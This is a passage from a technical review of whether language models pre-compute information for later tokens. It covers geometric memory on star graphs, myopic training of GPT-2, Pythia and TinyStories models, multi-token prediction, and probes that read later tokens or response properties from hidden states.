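In all the path-finding tasks so far, the graph was in the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, stored it in the model's weights instead. They trained a transformer on the individual edges of one large star graph, in both directions, until it had memorized them. They also trained it on the complete paths to the ends of some branches. For the other branches, the model saw every edge but never the complete path. The test prompt contained only the end of one of these other branches, and the model had to write the path to it from the center.

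Ordinary next-token training now succeeded on paths of six to ten steps. In the strictest version, path-finding training covered 75% of the branches and scored only the first node, the same limited signal that Xu and colleagues used. The model still predicted the first node for unseen branches with up to 100% accuracy. The largest graphs had 50,000 nodes and therefore at least 5,000 branches, so a random guess would almost never have been right.

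The explanation lies in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each node at the model's input. After training, the vectors for the two ends of a branch are more similar to each other than to the vectors of other branches. The model can therefore find the first step with a single comparison, by choosing the neighbor of the center whose vector is closest to that of the goal. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. If the vectors were unrelated to one another, the model would have to look up ten predecessors in a row.

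Two experiments support this account. Models failed to learn the path-finding task when their embeddings were frozen at their initial values. A model trained on the edges alone still developed the similarities, and a little further training on first nodes was enough for it to reach high accuracy on unseen branches. It is only partly clear why the similarities arise. A simple table of edges would fit the training data equally well, and on very small graphs a model can learn such a table in two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometric arrangement.

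The depth limits that Xu and colleagues report therefore do not apply to knowledge that a model has stored in its weights. Training can do much of the search in advance by giving related items similar embeddings. As a result, if the embedding of a goal resembles that of a node ten steps away, a probe may find the distant node in the hidden state even though the model performed no ten-step search.

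## Language models trained with less or more signal from later tokens

Researchers can set the depth of look-ahead in a path-finding puzzle, but not in ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance which words require early computation. They can instead change how much of the training signal comes from later tokens. If blocking that signal makes a model's predictions much worse, ordinary training must have produced useful pre-caching. Ordinary training probably failed to teach the model some useful preparation if extra signal from later tokens improves it.

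### Removing the signal from GPT-2

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights. They trained each version from random weights, with one pass through 4.6 million texts, each cut to 64 tokens, from the reading-comprehension dataset MS MARCO. They trained one version normally and one with myopic descent. A third, the locally myopic model, received its information about earlier positions from the normally trained model after that model's training was complete, and only had to predict the next token. The fourth had no access to earlier positions, so it predicted each token from the one before it.

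| Version | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

The loss rises by 2.05 without access to earlier positions but by only 0.12 with myopic training, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 relies mainly on breadcrumbs, because later positions can make good use of hidden states optimized only for predicting the next token.

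Part of that 94% comes from access to the earlier words rather than from breadcrumbs. Each hidden state starts out as an encoding of its own token, so even a myopic model has this access. Having "Texas" a few positions back helps predict "Austin" even if no layer computed anything useful at "Texas". If access to the earlier words accounted for 1.65 of the 2.05, for example, computation at earlier positions would account for only 0.40, and the 0.12 that the myopic model loses would be 30% of that. Measuring the real share would require a model that can attend only to the raw tokens, which the study did not include.

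The locally myopic model's loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens seems to reduce the ordinary model's accuracy on the current token only slightly. The true difference could be larger, because the local bonus is defined by the best possible weights, which training may not have found. The locally myopic model also used the frozen model's keys and values for earlier positions, so it could not learn its own way of extracting information from those positions.

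Wu and colleagues also compared the ordinary and myopic models position by position, on a sample of 100,000 tokens from a collection of books. The myopic model did better at the beginning of the sequence, then quickly fell behind. This fits the theory well. The first positions have little earlier computation to draw on, and the myopic model can use all its computation there to predict the next token. It does worse later because its computation at earlier positions was not trained to help with later ones. The ordinary model therefore gives up a small amount of accuracy on the current token to improve accuracy on later ones. Both losses were higher than on MS MARCO, at 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one, but the difference of 0.10 was similar.

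### Larger models

Wu and colleagues tested how the gap changes with model size by taking eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and training two copies of each on 10 million further sequences. They trained one copy normally and the other with myopic descent. From 70 million weights upwards, the difference in loss grew with model size, and they consider pre-caching no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. The informal experiments in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* suggest the same.

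These models started from published checkpoints rather than random weights, as the GPT-2 models had, so ordinary training had already produced whatever pre-caching they do. This could bias the measured gap in either direction. Myopic descent removes the signal that supports pre-cached features but does not penalize them, so some may survive and make the gap look too small. But updates that serve only the next token may overwrite these features before the model has learned to work without them, which would make the gap look too large. In that case, the trend would still suggest that larger models had more pre-caching to lose, but the measured gap would be larger than the extra loss of the best myopic model.

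The training settings also varied with size. The two smallest models had a learning rate more than three times that of the 70-million-parameter model, so the learning rate drops at the same size where the trend begins. The largest model trained in batches of 64 sequences instead of 512, so it took eight times as many update steps as the smallest. The two copies of each model had the same settings, so the comparison at each size is fair, but the exact shape of the trend across sizes is less reliable.

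In the gradient measurements on Pythia-410M, the next-token part was always larger than the part from later tokens. This does not show how much pre-caching there is, because the size of a gradient measures its strength only at one moment. A smaller gradient that keeps the same direction for thousands of steps can change the weights more than a larger one that keeps changing direction. Wu and colleagues infer that the next-token signal dominates training, which may be right, but the model could still do a good deal of pre-caching.

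All these experiments used sequences of 64 tokens, about two or three sentences, so they can't measure any benefit from preparing for the end of a paragraph or a function call 200 tokens later. Even the largest model is small by current standards, and if the trend continues, the gap for GPT-2 may be a poor guide to today's models.

### A larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger difference in smaller models. They trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, using ten random starting points for each kind of training. The ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This difference of 0.76 is far larger than the variation between runs, and it more than doubles the perplexity, from 12.6 to 26.8.

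| | GPT-2 on MS MARCO | Small transformer on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Update steps | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per sequence | 64 | 64 |
| Later losses train the key and value weights in myopic training | Yes | No |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.76 |

They also looked for features that myopic training might remove. For each token, they recorded its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words and how far through the original story it came. The model has to infer this position because each training sequence starts at a random point in a story. Probes for grammar did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones. When they traced the training signal in the ordinary models, the direct component influenced the grammatical features more than the pre-cached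 one did in every layer. This is unsurprising, since knowing that the current word is an adjective directly helps predict the next word.

For the feature tracking position in the story, the direct component had more influence in the first layer, and the pre-cached component had more in the second and third. The pre-cached influence appeared only after some training, which suggests that the model was forming a circuit that used the feature. But this feature probably doesn't explain much of the difference in loss, because being near the end of a story makes a happy ending more likely but has little effect on most individual words. The experiment does not identify what the myopic models were missing.

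Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but they measured loss on existing stories and did not compare the coherence of stories the models wrote. A model with a higher loss is likely to write worse stories, but the higher loss could come from poor recall of names in a model that still writes connected sentences.

### Where the gradient stops

Wu and colleagues cut the gradient before the key and value weights, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after them. This difference may explain part of the gap between 0.12 and 0.76. Suppose a later position in a story needs to recover the name "Lily" from the position where it first appeared.

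In Wu and colleagues' method, the loss at the later position cannot change what the model computed at "Lily", but it can train the key and value weights to extract the name. This matches their definition of a myopic model, which counts these weights as part of the later position's computation.

In the method Rofin and colleagues describe, the later loss can still train the model to look for certain keys and use the values it receives, but it cannot train the weights that produce those keys and values. Those weights are trained only by cases where a position attends to itself. Even if "Lily" is present in the earlier hidden state as a breadcrumb, the model may not learn to read it well. The 0.76 may therefore reflect poor reading as well as missing pre-caching.

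A model trained with the later cut can still read from earlier tokens. Its key and value weights start out random, and a random mixture of the numbers in a hidden state keeps much of their information. The myopic models of Rofin and colleagues solved the Majority task perfectly with this cut, though that task only requires counting all earlier tokens. Finding one particular token depends more on good keys.

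The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. The TinyStories models trained for only 1,000 steps, so a method that only slows learning would look worse there. They also have only four layers, which leaves little room to redo missing work at the current position, but the gap was smaller in the smaller Pythia models, which counts against this explanation. The training text is a more promising explanation. Children's stories repeat names constantly, and an induction head predicts repeated names well. If myopic training prevents the first step of that circuit from forming, as Rofin and colleagues argue it can, it will hurt prediction more on these stories than on varied web text, and that part of the difference would be genuine pre-caching.

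Neither study trained the same model with both cuts, so it is unknown how much each explanation contributes. Doing so on TinyStories would take little compute and show how much of the 0.76 remains when later losses can train the key and value weights. Until then, 0.12 is closer to the myopia gap as defined, and 0.76 measures the effect of a stricter restriction.

### Three ways to add signal

The opposite approach is to train each position to predict more than the next token. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer several output heads, each a single transformer layer, on top of a shared body of layers. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the first head predicts "is" from the shared hidden state at "Texas", and the second predicts "Austin" from the same state. The training loss is the sum over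 all heads. To keep the number of weights equal, they removed one shared layer for every head they added. After training, the model can generate text using only the first head.

With two prediction heads, the second head predicts "Austin" at "Texas", without access to "is". The loss on "Austin" therefore applies directly at "Texas" instead of reaching it only through attention. Training would favor representing "Austin" at "Texas" even without pre-caching, because doing so reduces the loss at that position.

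Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, name DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 as large systems that use multi-token prediction. If a probe finds information about later tokens in a model trained this way, the information may come directly from the extra heads that predict those tokens. In that case, the finding would be poor evidence about what next-token prediction produces by itself.

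Extra heads become impractical for distant tokens, because each further token needs its own head. Mahajan and colleagues instead used one extra head to predict a summary of the text to come. In the simpler version, the head predicts which tokens will appear within a certain distance, regardless of order. In the other, it predicts the hidden state of a second language model that reads the text backwards. Because the backward model uses later text to predict the token before it, its hidden state should emphasize the parts of the later text that are relevant to the next token. The backward model is as large as the main model, so this version roughly doubles the training compute.

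A third method changes the training data but not the architecture. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied part of the later text to an earlier point, between two special markers. On a star graph whose correct path is 7, 3, 12, 5, a training example might insert 12 straight after 7. The model then has to predict 12 before it has seen 3, which removes the shortcut of following one edge at a time. Half the training examples contained an insertion. After training, the model can write normally, or it can first write its own goal between the markers, which is explicit planning.

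### Gains on synthetic tasks

All three methods can help a lot on star graphs. Mahajan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 200,000 graphs with two branches, where picking a branch at random gives about 0.5 accuracy.

| Training target | Path of 6 nodes | Path of 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One extra token | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Four extra tokens | 0.97 | 0.48 |
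| Unordered summary of the rest of the path | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extra targets provide easier versions of the same search, much like the changes that made the task learnable for Frydenlund. At the start of a six-node path, a model that also predicts the next three tokens after the first has to predict the node just before the goal, which takes one lookup, and this model scored 0.98. The summary includes nodes at every distance from the goal, so there is always an easy case to learn first. Distance doesn't fully explain the results, though. A model predicting four extra tokens on the eight-node path stayed at chance, while one predicting two extra tokens on the six-node path reached 0.89, even though the furthest extra token is two lookups from the goal in both cases.

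Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights. On graphs with 20 branches and five-node paths, accuracy rose from 0.05 to 1.00, even when the model wrote the path without first writing a goal. On graphs with two branches and ten-node paths, accuracy remained at chance without a written goal but reached 0.91 when the model first wrote its own. The method therefore improved what the model could do in its hidden states, but longer paths still required a written goal.

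The gains were smaller on a task with no single decisive token, where the model had to trace an algorithm that groups a graph's nodes by which ones can reach one another. For the largest graphs, inserting random later steps during training raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.48 when the model wrote normally and to 0.51 when it wrote its own goal.

In another task from Mahajan and colleagues, each sequence consists of several unrelated families, and each family lists three children before their parent. Knowing the parent early makes the second and third children easier to predict. A model trained only on the next token eventually learned the task perfectly, so the extra targets could only speed up learning. The unordered summary sped it up when there were few families, but the benefit disappeared with more than six, because most of the summary then concerned families the model could not predict.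 The summary from the backward model helped regardless of the number of families. In prose, too, much of the later text is unpredictable from the current position.

### Gains on text

Mahajan and colleagues compared several training targets using models with 8 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. They tested the models on questions about science (ARC), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (MBPP and HumanEval+). The table gives percentages. For mathematics and programming, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

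| Benchmark | Next token only | One extra token | Unordered summary, 12 tokens | Unordered summary, 100 tokens | Backward-model summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 45.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 |

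Training with the long unordered summary, which solved the star graphs perfectly, gives scores 5.6 and 7.2 points lower than ordinary training on the two science tests. Training with one extra token improves programming scores but lowers mathematics scores. The backward-model summary does best overall, though it scores slightly below ordinary training on GSM8K, and its 0.9-point lead on MATH is within the margin of error.

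It is also unclear how much of this improvement comes from better preparation for later tokens. The main model learns from a second model of the same size, and learning from another model can itself improve performance. Mahajan and colleagues did not compare the main model with an ordinary model that had twice the computation. Their reported margins of error are probably too small. The margin on the science questions is often zero to three decimal places, which suggests that they repeated only the evaluation, not the training.

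Gloeckle and colleagues found clearer gains on program code than on prose. When models with 7 billion weights were trained on 200 billion tokens of code, predicting four tokens instead of one raised first-attempt success from 30.0% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 22.8% to 24.0% on HumanEval. Predicting eight tokens gave only 30.7% on MBPP and 20.0% on HumanEval. After training on a trillion tokens, the advantage of four-token prediction shrank to 2.4 points on MBPP and disappeared on HumanEval.

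The gain was much larger when the model read individual bytes instead of tokens. Predicting eight bytes at once raised success on MBPP from 19.3% to 32.3%, but predicting 32 raised it only to 23.0%. Eight bytes are about three tokens, since the researchers count about 2.7 bytes per token in their code data. The best distance in both experiments was therefore three or four tokens. Look-ahead this short may mostly help the model finish the current name or expression, so these gains are weak evidence that ordinary training misses long-range plans.

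On natural language, Gloeckle and colleagues again used models with 7 billion weights. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, two-token prediction made no difference, and four-token prediction did slightly worse than ordinary training. Both improved the models' summaries of texts, but by less after 500 billion training tokens than after 200 billion. On GSM8K, two-token prediction did better than ordinary training after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion. The researchers reasonably object that multiple-choice questions are a poor test of writing. However, the shrinking advantage on summaries and GSM8K suggests that part of the added signal's effect is to speed up learning that would also happen in ordinary training on more text.

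Thankaraj and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between puzzles and prose. They applied their method to TinyStories, inserting sentences such as a request that the third sentence from that point be a particular one. When the models wrote stories normally, GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the new model in 40% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 45%, and rated the rest as draws. It rated the same 100 stories from each model six times, and the reported intervals seem to have been calculated as if these ratings were independent, so the small difference could easily be due to chance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was also almost unchanged, at 13.27 against 13.19.

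When the researchers specified a later sentence as a goal, the judge preferred the new model in 77% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 17%. Only the new model had trained on such goals, while the ordinary model had only a few examples of the format in its prompt. The result is useful for controlling stories, but it measures how well the models follow a written goal and provides no evidence that the new model plans better in its hidden states.

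### Gains by model size

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion weights, and found that the benefit of multi-token prediction on code increased with size. The smallest model did worse with it, while the largest solved 17% more problems on MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval than a next-token model of the same size. Part of the reason may be the design of the comparison, because the multi-token models gave up a few shared layers, which make up a larger share of a shallow network's depth. But the trend agrees with the Pythia results, in which larger models lost more without the signal from later tokens. Larger models may have spare capacity for features that do not help with the next token.

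In a test of copying, by contrast, extra signal helped small models but not larger ones. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories, then replaced the characters' names in 100 test stories with random two-token names. Once a name has appeared, a model with an induction head can predict its second token from the first. Small models learned this poorly or not at all from next-token prediction, and much better when they also predicted the token after next. The difference disappeared at 100 million weights (not counting embeddings), so larger models evidently learn the skill without the extra prediction. One possible reason it helps small models is that they must predict the end of a name before seeing its beginning, which rewards retrieving the whole name early. Whether the benefit grows or shrinks with model size thus depends on whether ordinary training can already teach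 the skill.

Thankaraj and colleagues also found that size helps on star graphs. After training with inserted goals, models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights remained near chance on the ten-node paths when generating normally, while a model with 3 billion weights solved them perfectly. With ordinary training, the largest model also learned some of the shorter graphs. They suggest that larger models may be better at pre-caching. This is doubtful because most of the search on a star graph is needed to predict the next token. The larger model may instead be better at discovering a chain of lookups.

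Mahajan and colleagues report that their backward-model summary becomes more useful between 3 and 8 billion weights, but the evidence is mixed. At 3 billion, every version scores between 24% and 30% on the science questions, where guessing among four answers gives about 25%, so those scores can't be used to tell the versions apart. The advantage over ordinary training grew from 0.4 to 6.3 points on HumanEval+ and from 0.3 to 2.6 on MBPP, but on GSM8K it went from 2.6 points better to 1.1 points worse. The larger models also trained on four times as much text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

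## Reading later tokens from a language model's hidden states

Most researchers cannot afford to train a large language model a second time without the signal from later tokens. A much cheaper method is to generate text with a finished model and test whether its hidden states contain information about later parts of the text. Researchers have used this method to predict anything from the token after next to the length of a whole response. Their results are informative only relative to a baseline, because anyone can guess a good deal about the rest of a text from its beginning.

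### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tried to recover several tokens from a single hidden state. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and passages from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they tried to predict "York" and "City" from the hidden state at "in".

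They first trained linear maps from this state to the later tokens. They also copied the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as a request for more information, and let GPT-J continue from there. This worked poorly with ordinary prompts, so they replaced the words with ten vectors trained to make GPT-J produce the original continuation. This learned prompt predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy. A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, scored 20.1%.

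The linear maps did much worse. At layer 14, where the learned prompt did best, their accuracy works out to about 25%, only 5 points above the bigram model. The learned prompt may have done better partly because it had more information. In Pal and colleagues' equations, its input also includes the tokens in between, so GPT-J already has "New" when it predicts "York". Isolating the hidden state's contribution would require running the same prompt with "New" but without the copied state, which the study does not do.

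The test passages were also easier than average, because the researchers used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy on the token after next was 26% when GPT-J's confidence in the next token was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. This look-ahead is therefore strongest where the text is highly predictable. Accuracy on names that span several tokens was 44%, no higher than on other text.

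The learned prompt worked best in the middle layers for later tokens and in the last layer for the next token. This pattern is not evidence of pre-caching. A model can hardly predict "New" with confidence unless it has already identified the arena's location as New York, so the information about "York" in its hidden state is probably a breadcrumb, a by-product of predicting "New".

### Properties of a whole response

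In 2025, Dong and colleagues predicted properties of a model's whole response instead of single tokens. They saved the hidden states at the end of each prompt, let the model respond, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the response from those states. For the four properties with a fixed set of options, they balanced the data so that every option was equally common.

| Property | What the model had to do | Random guess |
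|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer a general question | – |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem | – |
| Animal | Continue a story with a new animal character | 25% |
| Option chosen | Explain briefly, then pick one of five answers | 20% |
| Whether the answer is correct | Analyze a medical or science question, then answer | 50% |
| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | Discuss the statement, then agree or express doubt | 50% |

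The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and the base models behind them. The probes' predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. The probes predicted the other four properties better than chance in both groups. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well. Within a family of models, the length and the animal were easier to predict in larger models. The probes predicted response length much better than the chat models did when asked to estimate it before answering.

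Random guessing is a weak baseline for these tasks because the prompt provides many clues. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem usually gets a long answer, and a problem with many quantities needs many steps. Models also get hard medical questions wrong more often than easy ones. A probe that detected only the type and difficulty of the question would therefore beat random guessing, even if the model had not planned any of its answer. A better baseline would be a probe on a different model that reads the same prompt but does not write the response. If the hidden states of the model that writes the response gave better predictions, they would probably contain something specific to the coming answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the information their probes detect influences what the model writes.

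### The coming paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph of a text using only the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the token that separates two paragraphs. They used a more informative measure, which is how much of the real text one would have to reveal to do as well as the hidden states.

They tried two methods. In one, they copied the states at all layers into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to a vector that SONAR, a separate model, can turn into text. The table compares the results with new paragraphs that Llama wrote from the full context. Similarity is the cosine similarity (maximum 1) between numerical summaries of the two texts. A language model judged the subject and details.

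| Source of the new paragraph | Similarity to the original | Related subject or closer | At least some supporting detail in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Text generated from an empty prompt had a similarity of only 0.20 to the real paragraph. When the prompt contained only the real paragraph's first five tokens, similarity rose to 0.50, and 17% of the generated paragraphs shared some supporting detail with the real ones. The hidden states therefore gave about as much information about the coming text as its first five tokens. With the linear map, the generated text usually had the right subject but rarely the right details. Copying the hidden states worked less consistently but sometimes recovered specific facts.

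Much of this success could come from the preceding text, which neither the empty prompt nor the five-token prompt contained. The fourth paragraph of an article about volcanoes is very likely to be about volcanoes, so a hidden state that recorded only the article's topic would do well on subject. Comparing the coming paragraph with another one from the same article would show how much the hidden state adds.

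Pochinkov and colleagues partly addressed this problem with texts whose topic changes between paragraphs, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They copied the states of each token around the break in Gemma-2-9B and measured how similar the text generated from them was to the second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The state at the break therefore contains information about the new topic. They conclude that Gemma forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

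The absence of the new topic before the break is weaker evidence, because a state copied from the middle of a sentence will tend to make the model finish that sentence, whatever else the state contains. If the prompt names both topics, as it did in a related experiment, the positive result at the break also has a simple explanation. The model only has to look up the second topic, and doing so helps it choose the next word.

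The results were weaker for whole documents. The outlines that a linear map predicted from the end of the prompt had a subject at least moderately similar to the document's in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24%. The prompts listed the topics to cover, so the matches in subject are not surprising.

### Eight tokens ahead

Ma and Rui tested look-ahead in general text as a control for their work on rhyme. They had three large models continue passages from the Pile and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the token a given number of places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the real token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than always guessing the most frequent tokens. Probes at the line break of a couplet were far more accurate at predicting a rhyme word about eight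 tokens ahead.

Exact words thus seem hard to read eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, but the probes may have been too weak to find the information in the hidden states. They learned from 1,000 passages, or roughly 100,000 tokens, while even the smallest of the three models' vocabularies has 128,000 entries. The Pile contains program code as well as prose, so a probe that merely recognized code should beat overall token frequencies at any distance. These probes did not, which also suggests that they were weak. The result is compatible with the findings on responses and paragraphs, because those concern lengths and subjects rather than exact words.

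*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) tested prediction eight tokens ahead in a much more regular kind of text. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to list 60 random guesses of adult heights in Britain. Each model wrote 69 lists with different starting values. At each comma, the researchers used a linear regression on the hidden state to predict the third number after it, eight tokens later. The regression explained more of the variation in that number as the list grew, reaching nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen.

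Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's own text filling the context. They argue that a human-written prompt differs from what the model would write, so the model is uncertain at first and its plan keeps changing. As its own output accumulates, its plan becomes more stable and early hidden states predict later tokens better.

Repetition could make the fit improve as the list grows, even without any plan. The models always chose the most probable token, which often leads language models to repeat themselves. Once a list repeats, its next few numbers can be predicted from the ones already written. Comparison with a regression on the written numbers alone would show how much the hidden state adds. The reported values may also be too high, because each regression had more than 3,500 inputs but only 69 lists, and was scored on the same lists it was fitted to. Overfitting would not by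 itself explain why the fit improves as the list grows.

In ordinary responses, by contrast, Dong and colleagues found that their probes for the animal and for the correctness of the answer were accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle, and more accurate again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. But they reused probes they had already trained, so accuracy could also have dropped because the model stores the same information in a different form in the middle of a response.

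### Replacing the state that predicts the animal

Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment, described earlier, repeated this animal task to test whether the information affects the story. They started with 1,000 stories and kept only those with the four most common animals, which typically left at least 600. Their probes on Llama-3 8B did about as well as those of Dong and colleagues. Probes on the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters scored about 0.6 out of 1, and those on the other Qwen3 models scored below 0.5.

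Swapping in the state from a prompt with a different animal produced that animal in fewer than 10% of stories, and changed the animal at all in fewer than 30%. The swap guarantees that the story starts with the other prompt's first word, and the new state also feeds into every later position. If the state contained a decision about the animal, the other prompt's animal should therefore usually have appeared.

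Some of those matches may be due to chance. If a disturbance changes the animal in 30% of stories and the model picks among the other three at random, the intended animal will appear in 10% of stories. Llama-3 8B responded more than the Qwen models, so the state may have had some influence there.

The probe and the model may both rely on the story's setting. A first sentence about a forest makes some animals more likely than others, and a probe at the end of the prompt can detect the forest. After the swap, the model can still attend to the original first sentence, so its choice of animal changes little. In that case, the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains information that influences the choice, but not the choice itself. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the experiment does not rule out a decision stored across several positions, but they consider planning unlikely because the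 text before the animal is so generic. In one story, the model wrote "a small, curious fox", and that description could fit many other animals.

### Immediate and later effects of a feature

Rofin and colleagues asked, more generally, whether the features that help predict later tokens are the same ones that the model computes for later use. They studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion weights, by removing features from the trained model and measuring which predictions changed.

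They obtained 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15. For each feature, they collected varied passages in which it was strongly active and found the position where it peaked. They set the feature to zero at that position only and compared the model's predictions over the next ten tokens with and without this change. Both runs used the same text, so the feature could affect later predictions only through the hidden states.

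The size of a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the removal. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the removal turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. With d₁ for the change in the prediction of the next token, d₂ for the one after that, and so on, the ratio of later to immediate effect is

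Q = (d₂ + d₃ + … + d₁₀) / d₁

If removing the feature changes the next prediction by 0.37 and the later ones by a total of 0.10, Q is 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27. Because the numerator adds up nine positions, a Q of 1 means that the feature affects each later token, on average, one ninth as much as the next one.

Rofin and colleagues derive Q to estimate the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence on a feature. Removing a feature moves the hidden state in one direction, and the gradient of each loss in that direction indicates how strongly training would push to restore the feature. To a first approximation, this push is proportional to how much the removal raises the loss. If the model's predictions match the true probabilities, the average rise in loss at each position equals the divergence. The other factors are the same for immediate and later losses, so they cancel in the ratio.

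The estimate therefore assumes a perfect model, which Gemma is not. It also describes only the forces that would maintain a feature at the end of training, which may differ from those that created it. Q does not account for circuit sharing, so a feature with a high Q may still exist mostly because of shared weights.

Dropping the features whose removal had little effect anywhere left 14,565 features. The table gives some of the lowest and highest values, with two typical ones in between. A language model wrote the descriptions from passages that activate each feature, and they are shortened here.

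| Feature | Q |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| French pronouns and their conjugations | 0.006 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Healthcare processes | 0.171 |
| Poverty and marginalized communities | 0.663 |
| Colons or other punctuation | 757 |
| Software licenses and permissions | 1,854 |
| Code structure and control flow | 3,309 |
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |

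Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both extremes of Q. The standard deviation of log Q was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides Q by about 5.1 and 3.4, respectively. When Rofin and colleagues strengthened features with a high Q while Gemma wrote freely, the model produced more code and punctuation than average. Strengthening features with a low Q had no such effect. The researchers suggest that formal text requires pre-caching because the model has to keep track of structure, as a compiler does when it parses a program.

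That is plausible for features such as class definitions, which constrain the text for many lines. But the most extreme values probably exaggerate the difference, because Q becomes enormous when d₁ is close to zero. In code, the next token is often certain, such as a bracket required by the syntax, and removing almost any feature then leaves the prediction unchanged. Each feature's Q is averaged over passages, so one such passage can dominate it. A Q of 13,711 indicates that the feature has almost no immediate effect in at least some passages, but its later effect need not be unusually large.

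### Which features predict later tokens

To measure look-ahead, Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map for each distance up to five tokens ahead. Each map transforms the hidden state so that Gemma's output layer predicts the token at that distance instead of the next one. They used singular value decomposition to rank directions in the hidden state by how strongly each map responds to them, then calculated how closely each feature aligned with the top-ranked directions. A feature that helps predict later tokens should align closely with them.

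If look-ahead came mainly from pre-caching, features with a high Q, which mostly affect later predictions, should contribute most to it. But the correlation between Q and contribution to look-ahead was negative at every distance, meaning that features that mostly affect the next prediction contributed more. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs, not from implicit planning.

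The result fits the other evidence from ordinary text, but it covers one layer of one small model and distances of at most five tokens. Linear maps may also miss the features that pre-caching produces. In the sine task, each stored sine is needed for a later answer, but it is only one of ten terms in the sum, so it predicts that answer poorly by itself. A feature in a language model that later layers combine with information from other positions would also predict later tokens poorly by itself.

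How often a feature is active could also matter. The researchers trained the maps on the Pile to minimize average error, and features that are rarely active there have little effect on that average. If class definitions and license texts are rare in the sample, their features will line up poorly with the maps, no matter how much they help when they are active. Repeating the test on code alone would reduce this problem.

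Even if the negative correlation holds in larger models, it is stronger evidence against pre-caching than against planning. A feature for "accountant" that makes a model write "an" has a large immediate effect, which lowers its Q, and also helps predict the noun two tokens later. Such a feature would strengthen the negative correlation, but Hanna and Ameisen count this kind of feature as planning.

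## Changing the planned word in rhymes, articles and code

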